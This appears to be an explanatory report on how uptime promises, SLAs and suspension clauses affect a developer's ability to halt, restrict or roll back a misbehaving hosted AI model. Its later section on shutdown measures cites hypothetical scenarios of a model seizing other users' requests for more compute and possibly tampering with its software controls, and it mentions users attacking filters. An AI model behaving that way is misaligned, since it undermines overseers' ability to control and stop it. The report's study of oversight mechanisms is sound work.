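# Uptime commitments and the ability to halt a misbehaving AI model

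## Uptime promises and ways of stopping a model

A hosted AI model runs in a data centre and answers requests sent over the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way, and most companies that build products on such models never hold a copy of the model. Whoever runs the machines can withdraw the model from everyone who depends on it, which a seller of installed software cannot easily do. This is useful when a model misbehaves, meaning that it acts in a way its developer did not intend and causes or risks harm. But the companies that run these models also promise customers that the service will be available. They usually state that promise as uptime, the share of a period in which the service answers requests, and many write a target into their contracts and reduce the bill if they miss it.

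### From developer to end user

Up to four parties are involved in supplying and using a model. A developer trains the model. A distributor, usually a large cloud company, resells access to it. A customer builds a product on it, and end users use that product, often without knowing which model it runs on. Some customers buy directly from the developer.

The distributor does not always run the model it sells. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began selling Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 through two services (AWS 2026). AWS runs the model on Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic runs it on Claude Platform on AWS and AWS handles login, access control and billing (Anthropic, *Claude Platform on AWS*). AWS's startup guide, *Build AI agents that scale*, treats who operates the "inference stack" (the hardware and software that produce a model's answers) as the most basic difference between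 the ways of buying Claude.

Where a model is hosted also determines who can switch it off. Anthropic can do so alone on machines it operates, but not on Bedrock, because AWS keeps each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

The chain was tested on 12 June, three days after the launch, when the US government issued an export-control order covering Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. AWS then told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes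 requests to many companies' models, also suspended Fable 5, and its notice *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* said it did not know if or when the model would return. Further down the chain, the workspace software company Notion disabled Fable 5 in its product and moved customers' agents to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), a copy of Notion's notice, gives the duration as 18 days and 19 hours.

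Everyone in the supply chain except the end user can stop a model, but only for those downstream of them. Notion can remove a model for its own users, and AWS can remove one from Bedrock. A developer that wants its model off everywhere has to shut it off in its own service and then rely on its distributors to act on a request to remove it.

### What a percentage allows

A service that promises 99.9% uptime may be down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers call 99.9% "three nines" and 99.99% "four nines", and each extra nine cuts the permitted downtime by 90%.

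| Uptime target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | A 24-hour halt, as a multiple of that allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 333 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 33 |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours | 6.7 |
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 3.3 |

A 24-hour halt reduces the month's uptime to 96.7%, below every target in the table. An accident can also break a 99.9% target. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records one on 28 April that lasted 78 minutes, nearly twice the downtime that target allows in a month.

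The measures above are all based on time. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in its reliability engineering handbook, argues that time is usually the wrong measure for a large service, because some part of the service is nearly always working somewhere in the world. Google instead divides the number of successful requests by the total. A service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail up to 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target.

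When a company halts one of its several models, its reported uptime depends heavily on how it measures uptime. Suppose the model handles a fifth of the company's traffic and the company switches it off for a day. The model's uptime for the month, measured by time, falls to 96.7%. Uptime across the whole service, measured by requests, falls only to about 99.3%, and it may hardly change if customers' software sends its requests to another model that day.

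An uptime measure that counts only server failures would miss the June withdrawal of Fable 5, because users got a different kind of error. On the web, codes in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s indicate a server failure. On the evening of the withdrawal, the programmer Simon Willison was sending Fable 5 a one-word request about once a minute. He got a normal reply just before 6:58 pm Pacific time, and a minute later got error 404 with a message recommending Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026). The same measure would count OpenAI's accidental outage on 25 July, when users got error 503, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

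### The error budget

Reliability engineers set an internal target below 100%, called a service level objective, and treat the gap between the target and 100% as an allowance for failure, called the error budget. Google argues that the last fractions of a percent cost a great deal and that users rarely notice them, since their own phones and networks fail more often than that. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) uses an invented game service that receives a million requests in four weeks. With a target of 99.9%, the team may fail 1,000 of them.

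The budget is meant to settle a conflict between product developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who want to slow them down because changes break things (Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes). Developers may release as long as some of the budget remains. Once it is gone, Thurgood's policy stops all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. Developers therefore have their own reason to be careful, since using up the budget could delay their next launch.

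This scheme is poorly suited to long halts. Google counts even network and data-centre failures against the budget, because it holds that everyone shares responsibility for uptime. If a team counts a deliberate halt the same way, a one-day halt at a 99.9% target uses up the budget many times over, and releases stay frozen until that day drops out of the four-week window. Google Cloud (2018) considers an outage that uses up a month's budget in a day and accepts that freezing releases for a whole month may be too much in practice, though it still recommends slowing them sharply. The team could probably release the corrected model during a freeze as an urgent repair, but it would lose its other launches, which is a real, if modest, reason to hesitate before a halt.

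Reliability engineers accept some downtime. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* (site reliability engineering) describes an outage under an error budget as "an expected part of the process of innovation", and Google classes scheduled maintenance separately as planned downtime. Google's chapter also discusses a case very similar to that of a misbehaving model. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load in a contact-management application, engineers should fix the fault while the service runs. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers find the cause and clean up. Engineers who halt a service still have to decide how to account for the downtime, but they accepted that a wrong answer can do more damage than no answer well before anyone had to apply this principle to a language model.

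### The uptime that providers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both post uptime figures on public status pages. The figures below come from OpenAI (2026) and from Anthropic's page on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) and 26 August (Anthropic, 2026). The API is the interface that customers' software uses to reach the models. Codex and Claude Code are tools for programmers. The last column converts each percentage to a 30-day month.

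| Company | Service | Period | Uptime | Downtime per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | APIs | Dec 2025–Mar 2026 | 99.99% | 4 minutes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Dec 2025–Mar 2026 | 99.91% | 39 minutes |
| OpenAI | Codex | Dec 2025–Mar 2026 | 100% | none |
| Anthropic | API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 6.0 hours |
| Anthropic | claude.ai | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 8.5 hours |
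| Anthropic | Claude Code | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.02% | 7.1 hours |
| Anthropic | API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 3.9 hours |
| Anthropic | claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 4.6 hours |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.38% | 4.5 hours |

On these numbers, Anthropic fell well short of three nines and OpenAI met that standard, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks. OpenAI warns on its page that it averages over all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so a particular customer may have had worse service. Its uptime figure for Codex is 100%, yet *Elevated Codex Error Rate* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident on 27 January that took two hours to resolve, which OpenAI had labelled "degraded performance". The Next Web counted roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page over about nine months, or 18 a month, a frequency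 that is not apparent from uptime figures above 99.9%.

An incident's label matters because common status-page software uses it to calculate uptime. According to *Display historical uptime of components*, Atlassian's manual for one such product, major outages count in full, partial outages count for 30% of their length and degraded performance does not count. GitHub uses the same weights and calls them industry standard. The software company incident.io also ignores degraded performance but counts partial outages in full, according to its help page *Status Pages*. Ten hours of partial outage in a 30-day month would therefore give an uptime of 99.6% under Atlassian's rule and 98.6% under incident.io's. Atlassian also lets companies edit their past downtime by hand, which it presents as a way to correct mistakes.

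Averaging uptime over models hides just as much. On 5 June an incident affected several Claude models. Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes and Opus 4.5 after two hours and 21 minutes, but the API has a single headline uptime figure. GitHub, whose Copilot coding assistant lets users choose among models from several developers, has gone further and moved failures of individual models from Copilot's record to a separate entry. Its reason, that users can pick another model, is reasonable, but the loss of a model no longer appears as a failure of the product.

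The withdrawal of Fable 5 fell entirely within the 90 days to 26 August. According to Notion's notice, the model was unavailable for almost 19 days, a fifth of that period. If Anthropic had recorded this as a major outage of its API, the API's uptime could not have exceeded 79%. Recording it as a partial outage, under Atlassian's weights, would have kept the figure below 94%. Anthropic published 99.46%, higher than its figure for the 90 days before the withdrawal. The company did post the suspension on its status page. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the entry, lists claude.ai and the API as affected and gives the severity as "Minor". Halting its newest public model for weeks evidently had almost no effect on Anthropic's published uptime, because the other models stayed available.

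### Outages and halts

A company can restrict a model or roll it back, which are milder steps than halting it. A restriction leaves the model running but limits who may use it, how much, or for what. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. A halt makes the model unavailable to all its users, temporarily or permanently, so it conflicts most with uptime commitments. A rollback need not reduce uptime, since requests still get answers, and a restriction reduces it only for the people or uses it excludes.

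An outage is an accident that engineers try to end quickly. On 12 February 2026, a routine update at OpenAI removed a setting that part of ChatGPT needed to direct requests. Successful requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, and OpenAI restored normal service within 20 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). A halt, by contrast, is downtime chosen to prevent harm. It should last until the danger has passed, and restoring the model quickly may be a mistake.

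An outage and a deliberate halt look much alike to the people who deal with them. The engineers who watch for outages are often the ones who would carry out a halt, and their alarms and uptime targets treat missing answers the same way whatever the reason. Status pages also mix the two. In November 2026, while repairing a fault that kept Claude from joining online meetings, Anthropic deliberately paused the feature that made Claude join automatically and posted the pause as an update to the same incident (Anthropic, 2026).

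Customers have even less reason to distinguish an outage from a withdrawal, because if a business's AI agent stops halfway through a job, the work is unfinished either way. Several Claude models began returning errors on 23 June, eleven days after the withdrawal of Fable 5. The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) treated the two events as parts of one bad month, and wrote that Anthropic now had to convince users "that the models work, and that the models are allowed to keep working".

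## What service contracts promise and when they allow suspension

Uptime promises and the right to cut a customer off usually appear in different documents. A service-level agreement (SLA) sets the promised uptime percentage and the remedy for missing it, normally a service credit that reduces a later bill. The general business terms contain a suspension clause, which lets the provider cut off access in stated circumstances. The drafters seem to have had server failures and abusive customers in mind, so a company that halts a model because the model itself is dangerous has to rely on wording meant for other situations.

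### The cloud companies' SLAs

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, AWS sells several developers' models on Bedrock, and Google Cloud sells Google's own Gemini models. The table below draws on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) and the June 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*. The Azure column relies on summaries by Redress Compliance, a consultancy on software contracts.

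| | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock | Gemini on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly uptime | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% (95% for some models) |
| What counts as a failure | The service does not respond | A request returns error 500 | More than 5% of valid requests return errors in the 500s, for at least five minutes |
| Credit, as a share of the month's charge | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99% | 10% below 99.9%, 25% below 99%, 100% below 95% | 10% below 99.5%, 25% below 99%, 50% below 95% |
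| Time to claim | Two months | Until the end of the second billing cycle after the incident | 30 days |

How a provider measures uptime can matter more than the percentage it promises. AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals, calculates the share of the customer's requests that succeeded in each, and averages those shares. Google adds up periods of downtime, and counts a period only if more than 5% of requests fail throughout it. If 4% of a customer's requests failed all month, AWS would calculate an uptime of 96% and owe a 25% credit, while Google would calculate 100% and owe nothing.

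Google's 95% uptime figure appears in the 30 June 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* but not in the 19 May version. It applies to models that Google lists as having "shorter availability" and allows 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month before Google owes anything.

Customers have to claim their credits. AWS asks for the words "SLA Credit Request" in the subject line, the availability figure for every five-minute interval that fell short, and logs of the failed requests. Google also asks for log files, and a customer who misses the deadline forfeits the credit. Redress Compliance reports that most Azure claims fail because customers have not collected the data to prove the breach. Providers therefore probably pay out much less than the amounts in their credit tables.

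### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise directly

OpenAI reserves its uptime promises for enterprise customers. *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime on capacity that the customer buys in advance for at least 30 days and uses with one snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model). OpenAI also promises a minimum speed, with a target for GPT-5.5 of more than 50 tokens (fragments of words) per second 99% of the time. According to an earlier version of the same page, if OpenAI misses both targets in a month, it gives the customer the larger of the two credits.

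For GPT-5.6 and later models, enterprise customers instead reserve an amount of spending per minute on a chosen model, according to OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*. OpenAI also sells faster processing without a reservation, but its *Fast mode FAQ* gives no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra, and for older models it mentions credits only for eligible enterprise agreements. OpenAI's help page for customers in general, *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?*, still says "We will be publishing SLAs".

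Anthropic promises less, offering only "best-effort availability" for ordinary requests, according to its *Service tiers*. A paid Priority Tier has a target of 99.5%, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and customers who still have it cannot use it for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts the availability of the Claude API as a whole at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, below the 99.5% target. Priority customers may have done better, since Anthropic serves their requests first.

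Customers who want a firmer promise about Claude can buy access through a distributor. AWS offers a general SLA for Bedrock and also sells reserved capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a 99.5% target for model responses (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier*, 2025).

Both developers make weaker promises about at least some of their newest models than about older ones. This is probably because demand for a new model is hard to predict, but weaker promises also make it easier to halt the model. People discover many of a model's faults only after its release, so a developer is most likely to need to halt a model while its promises about that model are weakest.

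### How an SLA counts a misbehaving model

The Azure SLA does not cover the quality of a model's answers, as Redress Compliance points out, and neither AWS nor Google includes quality in its uptime calculation. A model that started advising patients to stop taking their medicine would therefore still have 100% uptime if it answered every request promptly. If its developer then took it offline and requests started to fail with server errors, its uptime would fall and customers could claim credits.

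A halt may also not count as downtime under an SLA. Neither AWS nor Google counts error 404, the code that Anthropic's own service returned for Fable 5 after the June withdrawal. On a literal reading of these SLAs, a model that returned 404 for a month would be fully available, and the provider chooses which code to send. A customer could argue that no reasonable reader would call a missing model available, and an arbitrator might agree, but the definitions favour the provider.

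AWS has further defences. It measures availability only for "models that are available on Amazon Bedrock", so a model that AWS has removed arguably drops out of the calculation. It excludes causes outside its reasonable control, which could include a developer's request to withdraw a model. It also excludes failures caused by software that makes a model crash repeatedly or leaves it inoperable, but that exclusion fits a safety halt poorly because the misbehaving model was still running when it was stopped.

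Google could hardly argue that withdrawing its own Gemini model was outside its control. But it excludes errors that result from quotas, so it could severely restrict a model by cutting customers' quotas and owe them nothing. Redress Compliance lists content filter outages among Azure's exclusions, so Microsoft could presumably stop serving a model whose filter had failed, rather than run it unfiltered, without paying credits for the downtime.

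None of the three cloud SLAs expressly covers substitute models. If a provider redirects requests from a halted model to another that answers them without errors, the service counts as up. That gives providers a good reason to prepare a substitute, though customers may be unhappy with its answers. It is less clear whether a substitute meets the commitment when the customer has paid for a particular version. An OpenAI customer on Scale Tier buys access to one snapshot and could argue that answers from another are not what OpenAI promised to keep available. Anthropic's Priority Tier also covers a specific model version, but it does not support Opus 5.5, so a Priority customer moved to that model from an older one would lose the 99.5% target.

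Promises about speed can make even a mild corrective measure expensive. A developer may respond to misbehaviour by adding a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks any it judges dangerous. If the checks slow the model below its promised speed, the developer owes credits even though the service never went down. Google reduces this risk by timing answers only from the first visible token to the last, so a check on the request before the answer starts does not count towards the measured time, though a check that repeatedly paused the answer would.

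Customers also have trouble measuring speed for themselves. In a forum thread, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a customer asked how anyone could verify the guaranteed speed. A member of OpenAI's product team replied that the company was building a dashboard for customers whose contracts included the guarantee.

### A three-day halt in dollars

Suppose a customer is billed $100,000 a month for one model in one region, and the provider halts that model for three days in a 30-day month. If every request during the halt counts as a failure, uptime is 90%, which is in the lowest band of all three cloud SLAs.

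| Service | Credit if the halt counts as downtime | Credit if an exclusion or the error code rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | $25,000 | $0 |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | $50,000 | $0 |
| Amazon Bedrock | $100,000 | $0 |

The Bedrock figure holds only if the customer keeps sending requests to the halted model, because AWS treats any interval without requests as 100% available. A customer that switches to another company can therefore receive a smaller credit. If it switched after six hours, for example, its uptime would be 99.2% and its credit would be $10,000.

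The business loss could be much larger. In an invented example, a customer's product earns $1 million a month and cannot work without the model. Three days without it would cost the customer $100,000 in sales. If the customer also spends $40,000 on moving to another model and loses 2% of its subscribers for a year, the total is $380,000, most of it from the lost subscribers. Azure's credit would cover 7% of that and Bedrock's 26%, if either company paid. A customer that could switch models within an hour might lose almost nothing.

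The credit tables may also affect how long a provider is willing to halt a model. With a 99.9% target and no other downtime that month, a provider that stops a model for half an hour to look into an alarming report owes no credit. Azure's credit reaches its maximum after 7.2 hours of downtime, and Google's and Bedrock's after 36. Keeping the model offline for the rest of the month adds nothing more, so the credits discourage a provider from starting a long halt but give it no reason to end one after the maximum is reached.

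When a model on Bedrock is halted, AWS owes any service credit, even if the developer decided to halt it. Whether AWS can recover the money depends on its contract with the developer. A developer that halts a model on its own service loses sales while the model is offline. For a large developer with few enterprise SLAs, those lost sales are likely to exceed the credits it owes.

### Suspension clauses

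OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 lets the company limit or suspend a customer's access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". The agreement defines this as use of the services by the customer or its end users that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a credible risk of harm, an infringement of someone's rights or legal liability. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to give notice, though it can act first where necessary. It must also try to keep any restriction narrow and restore access promptly.

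There is a fair argument that this covers a model that misbehaves unprompted, because the definition does not require the customer to have done anything wrong. If a model gives dangerous advice to people who ask ordinary questions, ordinary use creates a credible risk of harm, and OpenAI can suspend it.

The rest of the clause supports the opposite reading. OpenAI commits to helping restore access once it has verified that the customer "has resolved the condition requiring suspension", which makes little sense if the fault is in the model. The clause also applies to customers one at a time. A company that uses the model to sort invoices could argue that its own use endangered nobody and that a narrow measure would not have affected it. OpenAI would probably win that argument if the model were helping people make weapons, but would have a harder time if the model had merely become too eager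 to agree with its users.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) allowed the company to suspend access to prevent "a security risk or other credible risk of harm", and did not mention whose conduct created the risk. That wording easily covers a misbehaving model. The later agreement narrowed the ground for suspension, perhaps to reassure business customers, which made it less suited to a fault in the model.

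A newer version of the May 2025 text took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The definition is probably unchanged, since the version that the General Services Administration approved for US government buyers on 30 April 2026 still uses the May 2025 one.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend any or all of its services if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". This would cover a model that tampered with Anthropic's own systems. But a misbehaving model usually endangers something other than the service. If a model helped a stranger make a poison while the servers were working normally, the clause would not apply unless Anthropic could argue that lawsuits or a government ban would threaten the service itself.

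Anthropic may also suspend access if the customer breaks certain rules, if a vendor cuts Anthropic off, if the law prohibits providing the service, or if providing it would become materially more expensive. The legal ground fits the government order of June 2026. The clause applies more clearly to a model that has become too expensive to run than to one that has become dangerous.

The gap probably matters less to Anthropic than it first appears, because the company disclaims all liability for the consequences of a suspension. It also sells the service "as available" and does not warrant uninterrupted use. A customer who showed that a halt fell outside the suspension clause would still have to identify a promise that Anthropic had broken.

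### Updates, force majeure and liability caps

OpenAI would find it easier to defend rolling back a model, or removing one model of many, as an update than as a suspension. Its agreement lets it update the services from time to time and defines "Services" as its business offerings in general, without naming any model. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI has to notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave on 30 days' notice. Leaving may be expensive, because the unpaid part of any minimum spending commitment falls due at once when an agreement ends, unless the customer terminates it for cause. The agreement does not make clear whether an unwelcome update counts as cause.

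A force majeure clause excuses a party from failures beyond its reasonable control. OpenAI's covers "governmental action", so it would excuse a halt that a government had ordered. It offers little help with a voluntary halt, because the company itself chose to halt a model it had trained. A developer that acts early therefore has a weaker excuse under this clause than one that waits for a government order. That is a bad incentive, although OpenAI's other clauses probably protect it well enough in practice.

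OpenAI and Anthropic also cap most liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is $1.2 million for the customer in the example. That customer would be unlikely to recover close to that much. Both companies exclude lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service, which is what a customer pays for during a halt.

OpenAI's liability limits do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer might invoke this exception because a halt is deliberate. But a deliberate act is not necessarily misconduct, and a company that halted a model on evidence of danger and kept a record of that evidence should face little risk. The risk is greater for a company that called a halt a safety measure when its real aim was to save computing power.

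The contracts also protect the developer if it leaves a misbehaving model running. OpenAI makes customers solely responsible for how they use the model's output. If someone sues OpenAI over an application that a customer built on its models, the customer has to cover the resulting costs. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make customers responsible for the actions AI agents take on their behalf. Some of these clauses might not survive a challenge in court, but as written, the contracts let the developer owe little whether or not it halts a model.

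OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of changes to its standard terms that materially affect customers, and Anthropic's changes normally take effect after 30 days. Either company could therefore add a clear right to halt a misbehaving model within about a month. But OpenAI could not impose that right on customers who had already signed their own order forms, and Anthropic's changes do not apply to past events.

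### What negotiated contracts change

Large customers negotiate their contract terms. In OpenAI's agreement, a customer's order form takes precedence over the general terms, so a customer with enough bargaining power can use the form to set different terms for uptime and suspension. For Azure, Redress Compliance similarly advises buyers to seek stronger service levels in their main contract with Microsoft instead of relying on the public SLA.

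Much of this bargaining is about capacity. eWeek's *OpenAI Turns AI's Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering* reports on a product called Guaranteed Capacity and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that customers increasingly want "certainty on capacity". Reserved capacity protects a customer from queues when demand is high. It does not in itself entitle the customer to a model the developer has judged unsafe, although a customer who has paid in advance will expect a partial refund.

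Commitments to a particular model snapshot are more likely to interfere with a halt. Customers like snapshots because an application they have tested on one version may behave differently on the next. They also want to know how long a snapshot will remain available, but the standard terms contain little about this. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the whole agreement without cause, but that clause does not set a period for retiring a single model. OpenAI's agreement requires notice of a material reduction but sets no minimum notice period.

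A customer might reasonably ask for six months' notice before the developer retires a model snapshot. But if the contract has no exception for emergencies, the developer would breach it by withdrawing a dangerous snapshot overnight. A retirement clause looks like routine planning, so this is probably the easiest way for a company to unknowingly give up its freedom to halt a model.

OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers shows how far such changes can go. A suspension may last only as long as is reasonably necessary to deal with its cause, and the customer gets a proportionate refund if OpenAI discontinues a service. An addendum also provides that no "material reduction in Services" takes effect without the government's consent. OpenAI keeps its right to suspend in a Security Emergency, but it could no longer withdraw an important model as a mere update, so the doubts about that definition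 matter more here than in the standard agreement. (Some other government contracts bar interruption more directly.)

A clause permitting safety suspensions could borrow most of its language from terms OpenAI has already used. The 2023 terms contain a suitable trigger, which is a credible risk of harm regardless of who causes it. The government agreement limits how long a suspension may last, and the May 2025 agreement requires the company to keep it narrow. The new clause would need to add that the model's own behaviour can justify a halt even if no customer has done anything wrong, and that the right to halt overrides any promise about snapshots or retirement.

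They would also have to decide how such a halt affects the bill. Counting safety halts fully as downtime would penalize the developer for caution. Excluding them would remove its contractual reason to hesitate, but give it a reason to call an ordinary outage a safety halt, which customers would struggle to disprove. A reasonable compromise would be to refund the capacity the customer could not use, charge no penalty, and require the developer to explain the halt in writing soon afterwards. If the customer in the example had reserved its $100,000 of capacity in advance, it would get back $10,000 for the three days.

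## How a deployed model is restricted, rolled back or switched off

A developer needs the technical means, not just the contractual right, to restrict or shut down a model that customers are already using. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the available measures into five classes: limiting who can use the model, how often they can use it, what the model can do, or what customers may use it for, and shutting the model down. These measures only work while the developer controls access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves.

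The times in this table are rough and assume the developer has already built the tools. The last column describes what customers experience, which is often worse than what an SLA counts.

| Measure | What the provider changes | Time to take effect | Service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Which accounts its servers accept | Minutes | Everything for excluded users, nothing for others |
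| Limits on frequency | How many requests its servers accept | Minutes | Some requests from heavy users |
| Limits on capabilities | Settings, filters or the model itself | Minutes for settings, weeks for retraining | Particular features or answers |
| Limits on use cases | Usage policy, or the model's access to tools | Minutes for tools, weeks for a policy | Everything for banned products |
| Shutdown | Whether any server runs the model | Minutes to hours | Everything |

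### Limits on users and frequency

Blocking an account is the mildest measure. Each request includes a key or login that identifies the customer, so the provider only has to set its servers to refuse that customer's requests. This works against a known person misusing the model, though that person may open another account. It does not fix a fault that appears in everyone's answers.

A developer that sells through an API often sees only the company whose application sent the request. O'Brien and colleagues note that identifying the people behind the request may require identity checks and data sharing with customers. Without these, the developer can either let a user's misuse continue or block the whole application for everyone.

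An allowlist refuses everyone except approved users. It lets a developer withdraw a model from the public while keeping it available to users such as emergency services. But approved users are still exposed to the problem that prompted the restriction. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company considers keeping its approved customers connected during an attack, then cuts them off too because the attackers could break into their accounts.

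Frequency limits cap the number of prompts, calls to outside software, end users or applications. A server that refuses a request over the cap normally returns error 429, "too many requests", which neither AWS nor Google counts as downtime. These caps help limit harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. They also slow AI agents, which may send hundreds of requests to complete one task. In another of the scenarios, a company raises its hourly prompt allowance, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour start to work properly. Some people then use the agents to destabilize a small country's government, and the company restores the old limit for most customers.

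A cap on prompts is of little use if one answer is enough to cause the harm. Someone limited to ten prompts an hour can still send 240 a day, and getting instructions for making a pathogen might take only a few.

### Limits on capabilities and use cases

A provider can limit some of a model's capabilities by changing settings. It can shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can process at once), reset long conversations, or switch off fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own examples. These changes take minutes, but they can break a product that depends on the restricted feature. An application that sends the model 200-page contracts will fail if the window shrinks to 100 pages, even though the model is running normally.

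A safety classifier is more selective. Developers can adjust an existing classifier quickly, but a new one needs training and testing. On a large service, even a low error rate affects many people. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would stop 95 dangerous requests, miss five and block about 50,000 harmless ones. If the provider returns refusals as ordinary answers, they do not lower its measured uptime.

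People also learn to get around filters. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which users of a leaked model develop attacks on another company's filters faster than that company can fix them. Retraining to avoid dangerous answers changes the model itself, but it can take weeks and may introduce new faults. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous output without removing the underlying capability, so a cleverly worded request may still bring it out.

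A developer can also forbid certain uses, such as applications where a failure could injure someone. Writing the rule is quick, but enforcing it requires finding out what each customer has built. Cutting off the model's tools is faster. The developer can switch off tools it runs itself, such as a web browser, and reject any request that offers the model a tool running in the customer's own software. Without tools, the model can still give bad advice, but someone has to act on that advice for it to cause harm.

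A slower alternative is to replace a general model with narrower versions, each trained for one application. This might suit a lasting problem, but it would not help in an emergency.

### Shutting a model down

A developer ordinarily halts a model by ceasing to send it requests and removing it from the list customers can choose from. On the developer's own service this can take minutes. O'Brien and colleagues also list cutting power to the machines, destroying the model, and barring its return until an independent review approves it.

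Cutting the power makes sense mainly if the operators no longer trust the software controls, for instance if the model may have tampered with them. It also stops other models on the same machines and erases the machines' working memory, which investigators may want to examine. Destroying the weights prevents anyone from using that copy again but barely speeds up a halt. Banning the model's return to service can conflict with a contract that sets a deadline for restoring it, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to negotiate exceptions to such deadlines and to uptime targets.

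Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts all have emergency shutdowns, some of them automatic because a person would react too slowly. An AI developer could also automate shutdowns for fast failures, but it would still need a manual control for problems that its monitoring misses. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that takes over other users' requests to obtain more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, but about 15% of their requests still get unrelated answers. The fault stops only when staff shut down the model completely.

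A halt cannot undo harm that has already spread. If a user has shared a dangerous design produced by the model, halting the model prevents it from producing more, but the first design remains in circulation. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this containment from remediation, which means fixing the cause and can take much longer. The model may have to stay offline until the cause is fixed.

Two early halts were relatively easy. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it generated fabricated information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few people had built anything on either model by then.

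### How a rollback works

The five-part scheme has no separate class for a rollback, which is a return to an earlier version. A rollback can be simple for ordinary software. It is harder for a large model, mostly because each server has to load the old weights before it can answer requests with them.

To roll back a model, the developer first needs a complete copy of the old version. This includes the weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which precede every conversation), the filters, the tools and the software that runs the model, because the model's behaviour depends on all of them. Storing the copy costs little, but keeping it loaded and ready to take all the traffic is expensive, because it could require twice as many servers, and companies short of computing power have other uses for them.

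Suppose a model runs on 1,000 servers and the developer has no spares. Engineers can take 50 servers out of use, load the previous version, test it, put them back and start on the next 50. If each batch takes an hour, the rollback takes 20 hours and removes only 5% of capacity at any time. Uptime is unaffected as long as the remaining servers can handle the load. But the faulty version still answers about half of all requests over the 20 hours, with its share shrinking after each batch.

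The engineers could instead convert all 1,000 servers at once. This would stop the faulty version immediately but take the service down for an hour, reducing the month's uptime to 99.86%, just below a 99.9% target. In this example, the uptime target discourages the method that protects users soonest, although a developer with another model ready to take the traffic could avoid much of the problem.

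Most operators would probably roll back gradually if the fault is not dangerous. They first send a small share of requests to the old version and watch for errors and slow answers before increasing the share. Answers already in progress finish on the faulty version. A long conversation can continue on the old version because the software sends the earlier messages with each request. But those messages include the faulty version's replies, and models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so some of the unwanted behaviour may persist until the user starts a new conversation.

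Rollback is harder when customers have chosen a fixed snapshot. If an application requests "the latest version", the developer can point that name at an older model. If it requests the faulty snapshot by date, the developer has to return an error or answer with a model the customer did not choose. Returning an error is more honest but breaks the application. Customers who stayed on the older snapshot never received the fault and need no rollback.

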